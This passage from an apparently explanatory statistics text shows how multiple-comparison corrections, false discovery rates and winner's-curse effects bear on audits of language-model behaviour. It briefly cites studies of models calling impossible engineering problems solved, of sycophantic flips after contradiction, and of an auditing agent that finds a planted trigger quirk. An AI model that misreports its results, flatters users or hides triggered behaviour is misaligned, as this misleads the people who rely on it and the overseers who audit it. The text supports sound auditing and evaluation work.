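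Labelling rules often change while researchers read the answers. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* gave models engineering problems with physically impossible loads or speeds. It used a text rule to find replies that admitted the problem was impossible but still reported it as solved. An AI assistant checked the rule on 26 replies, and the researchers used those same replies to correct it. They warn that the corrected rule may fit those replies too closely. In a later check, a model that hadn't seen the rule agreed with it on 32 of 38 replies (84%) classed as admitting the problem was impossible, just below the 85% the researchers had required in advance.

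Auditors also rewrite prompts after seeing some answers, perhaps because a request seems unclear, and these edits can change results a great deal. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) told nine models to answer in an exact number of words and varied only the wording of that instruction. Across the models, 54.9% of answers had the right length under the original wording and 48.2% under a longer one. Compliance was 36.7% when the number came at the end of the sentence and 33.8% when models were told to avoid any other length. An auditor who rewrites the prompt until an effect appears has several chances of a false alarm. With three independent versions, each tested at 0.05, the risk of at least one is up to 14%.

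Merging branches can also produce a significant result. In the invented audit, branches D, E and F have p-values of 0.219, 0.375 and 0.625. Merged, their discordant pairs divide 12–3, which gives a p-value of 0.035. Adding branch B makes the count 19–4 and the p-value 0.0026, which would pass the Bonferroni threshold for eight tests. Merging is legitimate if the auditor had a reason to group these topics before seeing the results, but eight branches can form 247 groups of two or more. Splitting a branch can do the same. If the ten discordant pairs in branch C divided 6–0 for short requests and 1–3 for long ones, the short requests alone would have a p-value of 0.031.

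Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that choosing an analysis based on the data matters even if the researcher runs only one analysis and never searches for significance. A p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with different data. If other data would have led to another test, that test could also have raised a false alarm. They stress that researchers can make such choices in good faith, because each choice looks reasonable given the data they have.

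In branch B, for example, the discordant pairs split 7–1 towards refusal with the note. Suppose the auditor sees this, reasons that a note about a safety test makes a model more cautious, and tests only for more refusals. The one-sided p-value is 9/256, or 0.035. If the split had been 1–7, the auditor might have reasoned that a model under test tries to be helpful, and tested only for fewer refusals. In either case the auditor runs one test and has a plausible hypothesis. But the correct p-value is 0.070, because both splits would have counted as significant.

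Fixing the analysis in advance solves the problem, and so does repeating the study with new data. Gelman and Loken note that researchers in some fields can't easily do either, since a political scientist can't hold another election to get more data. Auditors can repeat a study more easily because they can write new prompts and the model will usually still be available.

### Plans that reduce the correction

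An auditor who decides on a structure before seeing the results can often avoid correcting equally for every branch.

The simplest plan is to make *one pooled test* the primary test. The auditor combines the discordant pairs from all branches and tests whether the note has an effect across the whole set. In the invented audit, the pooled split is 39–10, with a p-value of about 0.00004. This test needs no correction, but it supports only a claim about the topics taken together. It can also miss an effect confined to one topic. If branch A kept its 9–0 split and the other 40 discordant pairs divided evenly, the pooled p-value would be about 0.25.

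If the auditor tests single branches only when the pooled test is significant, the Holm correction can start by multiplying the smallest p-value by seven instead of eight. If no branch has an effect, the pooled test limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. If at least one branch has an effect, at most seven can produce a false alarm.

The mechanical-limits study used a pooled primary test in its final experiment. An earlier experiment had suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 rejects more impossible problems when it can mark each part of an answer as solved or unsolvable. To test this format with three models, the researchers wrote 40 new impossible problems and gave each to two of the models. They fixed the success criteria beforehand, requiring a pooled gain of at least 20 percentage points with a p-value below 0.05, and a gain in every model. The models rejected 80 of 80 problems with the new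 format and 79 of 80 with the old one, so the result did not meet the criteria. All the prompts gave the physical limit, which made the problems easy to reject and left little room for improvement. The researchers reported the experiment's other comparisons, which were secondary, without a correction.

*Fixed-order testing* lets the auditor test single branches at the full 0.05 level:

1. Rank the branches before seeing the direction of any change, usually by importance.
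2. Test the first branch at 0.05.
3. If it is significant, test the next one at 0.05, and continue down the list.
4. Stop at the first branch that isn't significant. No later branch can be a finding.

The procedure keeps the family-wise error rate within 5% under any dependence between tests. The auditor can get past the first branch in the order that has no real effect only if its test gives a false alarm. The chance of that is at most 5%, and no other false alarm can happen without it.

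What the auditor can find depends on the order of the tests. If A comes first, it passes and the procedure stops at B. If C comes first, its p-value of 0.344 ends the procedure, and A cannot be a finding. Starting with the branch that has the most discordant pairs would be a sensible rule, but it also puts C first in this audit.

The *fallback procedure* is less risky. It gives each branch a share of the 0.05 in advance, and when a branch passes, it adds that branch's level to the next branch's share. With equal shares, every branch has a threshold of at least 0.00625, so A passes wherever it is in the order. If A comes first, B has a threshold of 0.0125.

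*Hierarchical FDR control* suits audits that cross several models with several topics. In a version that Benjamini and Bogomolov published in 2014, the auditor first selects models and then looks for topics within them:

1. For each model, find the smallest BH-adjusted p-value among its topics. This is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the model shows no effect on any topic, provided the tests are independent.
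2. Run BH at 0.05 on these p-values, one per model.
3. If $R$ of $G$ models pass, run BH on the topics within each of them at level $0.05R/G$.

The invented model has a first-step p-value of 0.031. If the other two models show nothing, it fails, because the threshold is 0.05/3 = 0.0167. If a second model has 8–0 splits on two topics and nothing elsewhere, its first-step p-value is also 0.031, and both models pass because the threshold for rank 2 is 0.033. The auditor then runs BH within each of the two models at 0.033, and branch A passes, as do both topics of the second model. Ordinary BH over all 24 branches would have rejected nothing.

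This plan helps when effects cluster in certain models. It limits the average share of false findings per selected model, but the share among all findings together can be higher.

### Planned and exploratory tests

A test is *planned* if the auditor fixed the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the data, and *exploratory* otherwise. Planned tests can form their own family as long as the report presents the exploratory ones only as leads.

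The mechanical-limits study's main experiment compared an ordinary prompt with one that penalised wrong answers, and with a set-up that gave models a programming tool. Splitting these comparisons by model, problem type and whether the problem was possible gave 40 exact McNemar tests. The researchers had fixed 28 of these in writing before the main data collection, and they report Holm-adjusted p-values for both families, the 40 and the 28. The table shows three results, all for the prompt that penalised wrong answers.

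| Rejection of impossible problems | Discordant split | p-value | Holm, 40 tests | Holm, 28 planned tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, disks | 13–0 | 0.00024 | 0.0095 | 0.0066 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, beams | 13–1 | 0.0018 | 0.070 | 0.048 |
| Opus 5, disks | 9–0 | 0.0039 | 0.14 | 0.094 |

The result for Gemini depends on which family of tests is corrected together. The smaller family of 28 is defensible here because the researchers specified it beforehand and labelled the other 12 tests as exploratory. Choosing between 28 and 40 after seeing the results would have been another hidden choice. Publishing both columns lets readers see how much the choice of family affects the results.

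The correction method matters even more than the family in this case. Twenty-seven of the 40 tests had five or fewer discordant pairs, too few to be significant even without a correction. Tarone's procedure, applied to the published counts, divides 0.05 by only seven, even with all 40 tests in the family. All three results in the table fall below the resulting threshold of 0.0071, and six of the 40 tests are significant, compared with two under Holm. However, the researchers could have relied on this result only if they had chosen Tarone's procedure in advance.

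Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, use "confirmatory" differently, for results that remain significant after correction. They studied software that automatically edits prompts to improve a model's accuracy. GPT-4o scored the prompts on 12 features, such as clarity and irrelevant information, and the researchers tested how an increase in each feature's score relates to accuracy on five types of task. Of the 60 tests, 11 were significant without correction, when about three would be expected by chance. Two remained significant after BH, and they call the rest exploratory. Both concern multi-step tasks, where edits that added irrelevant information were associated with a drop in accuracy of 6.0 percentage points, and edits that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a rise of 6.2 points.

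Surviving BH is evidence that these two associations didn't stand out among the 60 tests by chance alone. It doesn't make them confirmatory, because BH corrects only for those 60 tests. The researchers also chose how to group 11 benchmarks into five task types, what counts as a change in a feature, and how to adjust for differences between prompts. Other reasonable choices would have given different p-values. One of the two associations also changed sign in one check that left out a single dataset.

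A confirmatory test would take these two associations as hypotheses and test only them in new data, with the same definitions. Gong and Wen had suitable data for this, since their main analysis used 2,095 pairs of prompts from one piece of software and they had collected another 17,708 pairs from two others for replication. For an auditor, a branch that survives correction in an unplanned analysis is likewise a strong lead to test on new prompt pairs.

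### The case against correcting

Kenneth Rothman, an epidemiologist, rejected routine corrections in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). He argued that a correction reduces false alarms only by increasing misses, so it prevents errors only where no real association exists. He also objected to the underlying assumption that chance might explain every association in a dataset. He argued that scientists study nature because they expect regularities, and that they should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

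Rothman and later critics also object that a correction makes the evidence for one association depend on unrelated tests. This seems unreasonable in the case of branch A, whose p-value was significant after correction for eight tests but not for 24, although no answer on topic A had changed. A correction can also reward auditors for testing fewer models, since an auditor who skips the other two keeps the finding.

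These objections are convincing when the auditor would have reported topic A whatever the other tests showed, but they don't apply when the auditor looks through eight topics and reports the best one, because any of the eight tests could have produced the reported result. The relevant error rate is then how often such a search produces a finding when there is nothing to find. Without a correction, this rate can be as high as 34% for eight independent tests. Sander Greenland and James Robins answered Rothman in 1991 by proposing a different adjustment, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average instead of raising p-values.

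Whether to correct depends on the claim, as *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) illustrates. The study asked six models whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine, then contradicted each answer and asked again. It reports no correction for multiple tests. Its main claim, that contradiction makes models call more reviews genuine, needs none because it rests on a single comparison pooled over all six models (p < 0.001). The paper gives the average rise as 12.8 percentage points, although the rates it lists for the six models imply 11.2.

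The choice of correction does affect claims about individual models. Without correction, applying the paper's test to the published rates gives a significant rise in five of the six models. All five remain significant under BH, but only Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 do under Holm. Two others narrowly miss Holm's threshold of 0.0125, each with a p-value of 0.0127. These figures are approximate because the test treats the answers before and after the contradiction as independent, although they concern the same reviews.

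In a safety audit, missing a harmful behaviour may be worse than raising a false alarm, which strengthens Rothman's first argument. Suppose eight branches have 16 discordant pairs each, and one has a real effect with a direction share of 0.8. Testing each branch at 0.05 detects the effect 60% of the time and raises 0.15 false alarms per audit on average. Bonferroni correction lowers these figures to 35% and 0.03. It prevents 0.12 false alarms and adds 0.25 misses per audit on average, so it is worthwhile only if a false alarm is more than about twice as bad as a miss.

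That calculation holds only if every audit contains a real effect. If one audit in ten does, the correction prevents about 0.135 false alarms per audit and adds 0.025 misses. It is then worthwhile unless a miss is at least five and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Auditors rarely know how common real effects are, and they will disagree about how bad each error is.

Auditors can use different standards for follow-up tests and public claims. An uncorrected p-value below 0.05, or even somewhat above it, can justify writing more prompts for a branch, but a public claim about that branch should rest on a result that stays significant after correction for the whole search. Reporting the uncorrected and corrected p-values for every branch lets readers with other priorities apply their own standard.

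### Branches proposed by an auditing agent

Some auditors now let a language model decide what to test. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built an agent that looks for differences in behaviour between two models. The agent has ten turns, in which it can send prompts and request up to five answers at a time from each model. The team tells it to start by assuming that the models are identical and to look for evidence against this at the 5% level. The agent explores, forms a hypothesis about what differs and under which conditions, tests the hypothesis on other prompts and reports it if the results support it.

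Each condition the agent considers is a branch, so the family has no fixed size. The agent may drop several ideas before reporting one, and may not mention the others in its report. If it tests ten false ideas at the 5% level and reports any that passes, the risk of a false finding in one run is up to 40%. The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, got nearly 50 findings, and had another model select the three most interesting. Even if the risk in each run were only 5%, 50 runs on two identical models would produce at least one false finding 92% of the time.

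The team ran the agent on identical models and found that it rarely reported a difference. This check is useful because it measures the error rate of the entire search, including the ideas that the agent dropped. It needs many runs, though, because fifty runs without a false finding would show only that the error rate is probably below 6%.

A test on identical models also can't show whether the agent finds the right branch. In experiments with artificial quirks, the agent identified the unusual behaviour more reliably than the condition that triggered it. One model used the opposite indentation in Python code whenever a prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported the difference in indentation but attributed it to Python code in general, so an auditor who relied on this report would be wrong about where the effect occurs.

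Google DeepMind expects far fewer false positives if one run proposes hypotheses and a separate run tests them. The second run needs new prompts for its statistical tests to be valid, because the agent chose its hypothesis to fit the old ones. The auditor should also record every hypothesis sent for testing, including those that fail, and count a revised hypothesis as a new one.

If the number of proposals is known before validation begins, the auditor can apply Holm to them. If proposals keep arriving, the auditor can set the level for the $j$th one in advance:

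$$\alpha_j = \frac{0.05}{j(j+1)}$$

The first three proposals have levels of 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. The levels never add up to more than 0.05, however many proposals follow, so the family-wise error rate stays within 5%. Later proposals need more evidence. If all the discordant pairs point the same way, the first proposal needs seven of them to pass, the third needs nine and the tenth needs 13. Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, is less strict. It controls a rate similar to the FDR and restores part of the allowance after each discovery, so an agent that finds real effects can keep testing.

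## Why a single surviving branch can be false or exaggerated

Branch A is the only branch of the invented audit that stays significant under Bonferroni, Holm or BH, but the effect on topic A may still be absent or smaller than the data show. When power is low, a large share of sole surviving branches can be false. The real ones usually look stronger than they are, because a small branch can pass only with an extreme result.

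### From a 5% error rate to a 95% probability

The argument for trusting branch A goes like this:

1. The correction keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.
2. Branch A is significant after the correction.
3. The effect in branch A is therefore at least 95% likely to be real.

The first two statements are true, but the third doesn't follow. The 5% is a share of all audits, including those that find nothing, while the third statement concerns only audits in which exactly one branch survives. Suppose 40 of 1,000 audits produce a false alarm, an error rate of 4%. If only 130 audits find anything, those 40 make up almost a third of them.

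A single surviving branch can have more than a 5% chance of being false even when the false discovery rate (FDR) is controlled at 5%. The FDR is the share of findings that are false, averaged over all audits, and audits that find nothing count as zero. When only one branch survives, that share is either 0 or 1, so an average of 5% can come from many audits with no findings and a few whose only finding is false.

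### How often a sole survivor is false

Calculating the probability that a sole survivor is false requires assumptions about how many branches have real effects and how often the test detects them. Suppose an audit has eight independent branches, exactly one of which has a real effect, and the auditor tests each at the Bonferroni level of 0.00625. Suppose also that a branch without an effect passes with exactly that probability. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 such audits, with a power of 0.10 or 0.80 for the real branch, and of 1,000 audits without any real effect.

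| Result | One real branch, power 0.10 | One real branch, power 0.80 | No real branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No branch survives | 861 | 191 | 951 |
| Only the real branch survives | 96 | 766 | 0 |
| Only a branch without an effect survives | 38 | 8 | 48 |
| Two or more branches survive | 5 | 35 | 1 |

The correction works as intended in all three columns, since at most 49 of 1,000 audits contain a false alarm. With a power of 0.80, only 8 of the 774 sole survivors are false, or 1%. With a power of 0.10, 38 of 134 are false, or 28%. The number of audits with a false alarm is the same in both columns, but low power removes most of the true findings that would otherwise outnumber the false ones.

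The auditor may also be looking for an effect that doesn't exist on any topic. If half of all audits have no real branch and the other half have one real branch, tested with a power of 0.10, the first and third columns count equally. Together they contain 86 false sole survivors and 96 true ones, so 47% of sole survivors are false.

Readers can enter their own values in the general formula. Let $h$ be the share of audits with exactly one real branch, and assume that the others have none. Let $w$ be the power, $m$ the number of branches and $\alpha$ the level for each test. Then

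$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{sole survivor}) = \frac{F}{F + h\,w\,(1-\alpha)}$$

$$F = h\,(m-1)\,\alpha\,(1-w) + (1-h)\,m\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)$$

The first term of $F$ covers audits in which the test misses the real branch and one of the others passes by chance. The second term covers false alarms in audits without a real branch. With $h = 1$, $w = 0.10$, $m = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.00625$, $F$ is 0.0394 and the formula gives 0.0394/0.1388, or 28%.

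### The positive false discovery rate

Storey (2003), in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, proposed an error rate that leaves out audits without findings. With $V$ false rejections among $R$ rejections, the *positive false discovery rate* (pFDR) is

$$\text{pFDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{R} \,\middle|\, R > 0\right] = \frac{\text{FDR}}{P(R>0)}$$

The vertical bar means that the average covers only audits with at least one rejection. In the first column of the table, the FDR is 4.1% and 13.9% of the audits have at least one rejection, so the pFDR is 4.1/13.9, or 29%. This is slightly higher than the 28% for sole survivors because it also covers the few audits with two or more findings.

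Storey warns against confusing the FDR with the pFDR. A procedure that keeps the FDR at 10% and rejects something in half of all studies guarantees only that the pFDR is at most 20%. He names a 1998 genetics paper that made this mistake and notes that later critics found its results could be very misleading because of it.

Benjamini and Hochberg had set the pFDR aside because it always equals 1 when there are no real effects. Storey replies that it should equal 1 in that case, since every finding is false. He suggests fixing the significance threshold and then estimating the pFDR. This works when a study has thousands of tests, but eight p-values are too few to estimate what share of the null hypotheses is true.

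He also proved a simpler formula for independent tests. If each branch has a real effect with probability $s$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pFDR} = \frac{(1-s)\,\alpha}{(1-s)\,\alpha + s\,w}$$

This is also the probability that any particular surviving branch is false. With $s = 1/8$ and a power of 0.10, it is 30%. The value is a little higher than before because some audits now have no real branch and others have several. The number of branches affects the result only through the Bonferroni level. *False discovery and false nondiscovery rates in single-step multiple testing procedures* shows that the right-hand side of the formula is an upper bound for the pFDR when the tests depend on one another in certain common ways.

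The formula averages over all branches that pass, so a branch that only just passes deserves less trust than that average suggests. With 13 discordant pairs, both a 13–0 and a 12–1 split pass Bonferroni. If one branch in eight has a real effect and its direction share is 0.7, a survivor with a 13–0 split has a 15% probability of being false, and one with a 12–1 split has a 29% probability. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (2025) distinguishes the probability of a false finding among all results at least as extreme as the observed one from the probability among results close to it. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) uses a limit of 20% for the second probability, which corresponds to only 5% to 15% for the first.

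### The share of real branches is unknown

This calculation depends on $s$, which nobody knows. An auditor who says that 28% of sole survivors are false has assumed that one branch in eight is real, and an auditor who assumes a larger share will get a lower percentage. The power is also unknown, because it depends on the size of the effect.

Companies that run many similar experiments can estimate $s$ from past results. In *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026) discuss experiments that compare two versions of a product on different users. If 30% of such experiments involve a real effect, about 12% of the significant results are false at a level of 0.05 and a power of 0.85. Schultzberg and Frånberg use Storey's formula but call the result the FDR. The FDR and pFDR are nearly equal when a company runs so many tests that at least one is always significant.

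They say a usable estimate needs at least 200 past experiments, all from the same programme. Even a larger collection can give a misleading estimate if it contains mainly successes or mixes different kinds of experiments. Few auditors have 200 comparable branches, and published audits may overstate how common effects are, because striking results are easier to publish.

Without an estimate of $s$, an auditor can still turn the formula around and ask how common real effects must be for the 95% claim to hold. A surviving branch is at least 95% likely to be real if

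$$s \ge \frac{19\,\alpha}{19\,\alpha + w}$$

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. With a power of 0.80 and a level of 0.00625, this is 13%, or about one branch in eight. With a power of 0.10, it is 54%. Anyone who trusts a survivor of the low-powered audit at 95% is therefore assuming that effects exist on more than half of the topics, which the correction gives no reason to believe.

### The probability for branch A

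The calculations so far assume that a branch without an effect passes with a probability of 0.00625. Branch A has nine discordant pairs and passes only with a 9–0 or 0–9 split, so its actual false alarm risk is 0.0039. Using this number and the power for nine discordant pairs gives the probability that such a survivor is false:

| Share of branches with a real effect | Direction share 0.9 | Direction share 0.8 | Direction share 0.7 |
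|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 1 in 8 | 7% | 17% | 40% |
| 1 in 16 | 13% | 30% | 59% |
| 1 in 50 | 33% | 59% | 83% |

The strength of the evidence from a passing branch depends on the test's power relative to its false alarm risk. If real effects have a direction share of 0.9, a branch with a real effect passes 39% of the time, which is 99 times as often as a branch without one. Passing is then strong evidence of a real effect, even though the test misses most real effects. If the direction share is 0.7, a branch with a real effect passes only ten times as often as one without, and the chance that a passing branch is real depends heavily on how common real effects are.

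The calculation also treats a split in either direction as a survivor. If the auditor knew beforehand that the note could only raise refusals, the direction of the 9–0 split would be additional evidence, and the 40% in the table would fall to 25%.

For the invented audit, the first row may be closer to the truth than the last. The discordant pairs in the seven other branches split 30–10 towards refusal with the note, which suggests the note affects several topics. A joint model of all branches can use this information, but a correction ignores it. The lower rows are more relevant to someone who audits 50 unrelated behaviours and finds a single 9–0 split, because the other branches don't support that finding.

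### Why a real effect looks too large

Suppose that the effect on topic A is real and its true direction share is 0.7, an excess of 0.2 over the one half expected without an effect. With nine discordant pairs, the branch passes only if all nine change in the same direction, which happens 4% of the time. The observed direction share is then 1.0, an excess of 0.5, so every significant result shows 2.5 times the true excess.

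Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a *Type M error*, for magnitude. Their *exaggeration ratio* is the average absolute value of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. They also define a *Type S error*, for sign, as a significant estimate in the wrong direction. The table applies both ideas to a branch with nine discordant pairs at the Bonferroni level for eight tests.

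| True direction share | Chance of passing | Exaggeration ratio | Survivors in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 39% | 1.25 | practically none |
| 0.8 | 13% | 1.7 | practically none |
| 0.7 | 4% | 2.5 | 0.05% |
| 0.6 | 1% | 5 | 2.5% |
| 0.55 | 0.5% | 10 | 14% |

Differences in refusal rates are exaggerated even more, because a branch with many discordant pairs is also more likely to pass. With 12 prompt pairs and eight branches, a branch needs at least nine discordant pairs, all in the same direction, to pass, so every survivor shows a change in the refusal rate of at least 75 percentage points. If half of all pairs are discordant on average and the direction share is 0.7, the true rise is 20 points, and it looks almost four times as large in a surviving branch. A true rise of 40 points would still look almost twice as large as it is.

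Gelman and Carlin calculate the same quantities for larger studies with normally distributed estimates, using a significance level of 0.05. At 80% power, significant estimates are 1.12 times too large on average and almost never have the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10%. In the table above, wrong signs are rare even at 4% power, because the Bonferroni level is stricter than 0.05 and a weak effect in one direction seldom produces nine changes in the other.

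Gelman and Carlin give the example of a psychology study that found a difference of 17 percentage points in voting preference between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a p-value of 0.035. They consider 2 points a generous guess at the true difference, because polls show that voters rarely change sides during a campaign. If the true difference were 2 points, the study's standard error of 8.1 points would give it a power of only 6%. Its significant results would be 9.7 times too large on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

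A large sample doesn't rule this out if the effect is small. In another of their examples, a survey of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child. Known influences on the sex ratio rarely exceed 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, significant results from such a survey would be eight times too large on average, and 19% would have the wrong sign.

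These calculations need an effect size from outside the study. If the auditor took branch A's observed direction share of 1.0 as the true one, every branch with nine discordant pairs would pass. The calculated power would be 100% and the exaggeration ratio 1, so the audit would appear to have no problem. Gelman and Carlin point out this circularity. They also reject the common belief that a significant result from a low-powered study is especially impressive because the study was unlikely to produce one.

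Exaggeration also leads researchers to plan follow-up studies that are too small. In *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, Tanboga (2026) gives the example of a small trial in which a treatment seems to reduce the rate of a medical event by 35% when the true reduction is 8%. The researchers calculate that 500 patients will be enough to confirm the result. They find no effect in the larger trial, so the treatment appears to have failed. Similarly, an auditor who believes that branch A's direction share is 1.0 would plan for six new discordant pairs, since a 6–0 split is significant in a single test. If the true share is 0.7, that follow-up would have 12% power.

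A stricter correction makes a surviving branch more likely to be real, but its estimated effect is more exaggerated. Without correction, a branch with nine discordant pairs passes with a 9–0 or 8–1 split. If one branch in eight has a real effect with a direction share of 0.7, 58% of the branches that pass are false, and the real effects look 2.1 times as strong as they are. With Bonferroni, 40% are false, and the real effects look 2.5 times as strong as they are.

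Statisticians disagree about how useful these error types are. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, reports that he and his colleagues reject them for designing studies or interpreting results, and quotes Gelman himself as writing that their main value is rhetorical. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, had said that he wouldn't normally use these tools in his own work because he prefers not to summarise results by statistical significance.

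This criticism is fair if an auditor treats the exaggeration ratio as a correction. Dividing branch A's excess of 0.5 by 2.5 gives 0.2 only because the ratio was calculated from an assumed true excess of 0.2. The minimum of 75 percentage points follows from the number of prompt pairs and the threshold, without that assumption, so an auditor can calculate it before running the audit. If nobody considers an effect of that size plausible, any surviving branch will be either false or exaggerated.

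### The winner's curse in leaderboards

Selection also inflates results even without a significance test. When researchers pick the best of several noisy scores, that score is usually high partly by luck. Economists call this effect the *winner's curse* because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect in public leaderboards, which rank language models by their average score on a set of tasks. Their method estimates how much of the top score is luck:

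1. Draw a random sample of tasks from the benchmark, with replacement. The sample is smaller than the benchmark, for example 268 tasks out of 500.
2. Rank all models on this sample and note which one comes first.
3. Subtract that model's score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Scale the average down, because the full benchmark has more tasks and therefore less noise than the samples.

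The procedure estimates the bias in the top score and subtracts it from that score. It also gives an adjustment for every other rank. The samples are smaller than the benchmark because ordinary resampling, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, can fail when several models are nearly tied.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The estimated bias in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. The two largest biases came from the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, two of the 173 entries shared first place at 79.2%, and the adjustment lowered this to 78.3%. The best score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated bias of 0.9 points.

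In a test of the correction, models were ranked on half of a benchmark's tasks and the leader was scored on the other half. The leader's score dropped by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this gap to 0.73. Halving the number of tasks makes the bias about 1.4 times as large, so the 2.38 points overstate the bias on published leaderboards, which use the full benchmark. In simulated benchmarks with known true scores, the correction reduced the bias from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The correction can still remove too little or too much when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise.

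### The winner's curse in prompt tuning

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied software that tries many prompts for a model and keeps the best. A developer who scores a shortlist of prompts on a set of questions and reports the highest score uses the same data to choose a prompt and to measure its performance.

The proposed method, SIREN, splits the questions into two halves. It uses one half to set the weight of each shortlisted prompt and the other to score the prompts, then averages the weighted scores over ten such splits. The main experiment used maths and law questions, two tuning programs, 11 models and four limits on the amount of tuning, which made 176 combinations. It compared the reported scores with a reference based on 100,000 random splits of the same results.

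Depending on the subject and the tuning program, the highest score was 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference on average, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of it. Most of the gap between the highest score and the reference probably comes from how the reference is defined rather than from a winner's curse. The reference is based on a rule that chooses among the shortlisted prompts at random, with slightly better odds for the higher-scoring ones. With the experiment's settings, a prompt that scores 35% gets a weight of 51%, against 49% for one that scores 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and the best prompt can beat that average because it is a better prompt.

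Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap mixes the two causes. To separate them, they compared each reported score with how well the same rule does on fresh questions. The highest score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's estimate by 0.24, so in this experiment reporting the highest score was about as accurate as using the proposed correction. The paper's simulations do show the winner's curse, since the highest score became more inflated as the number of candidate prompts grew.

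### How far leaderboards resemble audits

An auditor who picks the most striking of eight branches makes the same kind of selection as a reader who looks at the top of a leaderboard. In both cases, selection bias increases with more candidates and fewer observations. Xu and colleagues show that for closely matched models, this bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

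Audit branches are far smaller than most benchmarks, so the bias from selecting the highest result is larger. Suppose the note has no effect and each of eight independent branches has nine discordant pairs. The highest direction share among them will average 0.73, although the true value is 0.5 in every branch. The same kind of selection biases leaderboard scores by a few percentage points. Requiring significance adds a second selection that leaderboards don't have. A model can lead a leaderboard by a small margin, but a branch with nine discordant pairs survives only if its direction share is 1.0 (or 0, if all the changes go the other way).

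A leaderboard's top model may be slightly worse than its score suggests but is usually still capable, whereas the whole effect found in an audit's surviving branch may be noise.

The bootstrap correction for leaderboards doesn't work for a branch like A. All of A's discordant pairs changed in the same direction, so every random sample of them has a direction share of 1.0, the same as the full branch. Whenever A comes first, the estimated bias is therefore zero, and the correction subtracts nothing. Splitting the data, as SIREN does, would avoid this problem but leave only six of the 12 prompt pairs for estimating the effect. Writing new prompt pairs for topic A gives an estimate free of this selection without giving up any of the original data.

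## Whether the surviving branch differs from the others

In the invented audit, the data count against the claim that the note affects only topic A, even if only branch A survives the correction. Most of the other branches lean in the same direction as A, and a single shift shared by all eight topics fits the results well with no extra effect on topic A.

### Three claims about one branch

A sole surviving branch can suggest three different claims:

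- The note changes refusals on topic A.
- The note changes refusals on topic A and on no other topic.
- The note has a larger effect on topic A than on the other topics.

Bonferroni, Holm and BH are relevant only to the claim that the note changes refusals on topic A. They are applied to tests that compare each branch's direction share with one half, not with the other branches. To claim that the note affects only topic A, the auditor would also need evidence that any effect on the other seven topics is negligible. Non-significant results don't provide that evidence, especially in branches as small as E to H. To claim that the effect is larger on topic A than on the others, the auditor has to test the difference between them.

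Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, point out that a change from significant to non-significant is often not significant itself. They mean more than that any threshold is arbitrary. Gelman (2019), in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which most researchers would read as very strong evidence and no evidence. They correspond to estimates 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero. If the two experiments are identical in design, the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of each estimate, so the difference is only

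$$\frac{2.81 - 1.28}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.08$$

standard errors from zero. That gives a p-value of 0.28, so the two experiments may well have measured the same effect.

Published studies often mistakenly conclude that two effects differ because only one is statistically significant. Statistics Done Wrong's *When differences in significance aren't significant differences* describes a study that concluded that men with more older brothers are more likely to be homosexual. The number of older brothers had a significant effect and the number of older sisters didn't, but that doesn't by itself establish that the two effects differ.

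In the invented audit, branch A split 9–0 and passed every correction except BY, while branch B split 7–1 and failed them all, but the two branches don't differ significantly. Together they have 17 discordant pairs, one of which goes against the suspected direction. If both topics have the same direction share, that exception is equally likely to be any of the 17 pairs, so the probability that it falls in branch B is 8/17. The p-value for a difference between A and B is therefore 0.47. Even branch G, which split 2–2, doesn't differ significantly from A (p = 0.077, before any correction for choosing these two branches).

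### Branch A against the other seven

Without branch A, the discordant pairs split 30–10 (two-sided exact p = 0.002), so the auditor can't say that the note affects only topic A. Selecting A for its one-sided split doesn't inflate this result, because the selection removes the branch that most favours the suspected direction. Branch B isn't solely responsible for the result, since the six branches left without A and B split 23–9 (p = 0.020).

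To test whether topic A has a stronger effect, the auditor can compare its 9–0 split with the 30–10 split of the rest. *Fisher's exact test* takes the total of ten exceptions as given and asks how likely chance is to distribute them this unevenly. If every topic has the same direction share, the probability that none of the ten falls in branch A is

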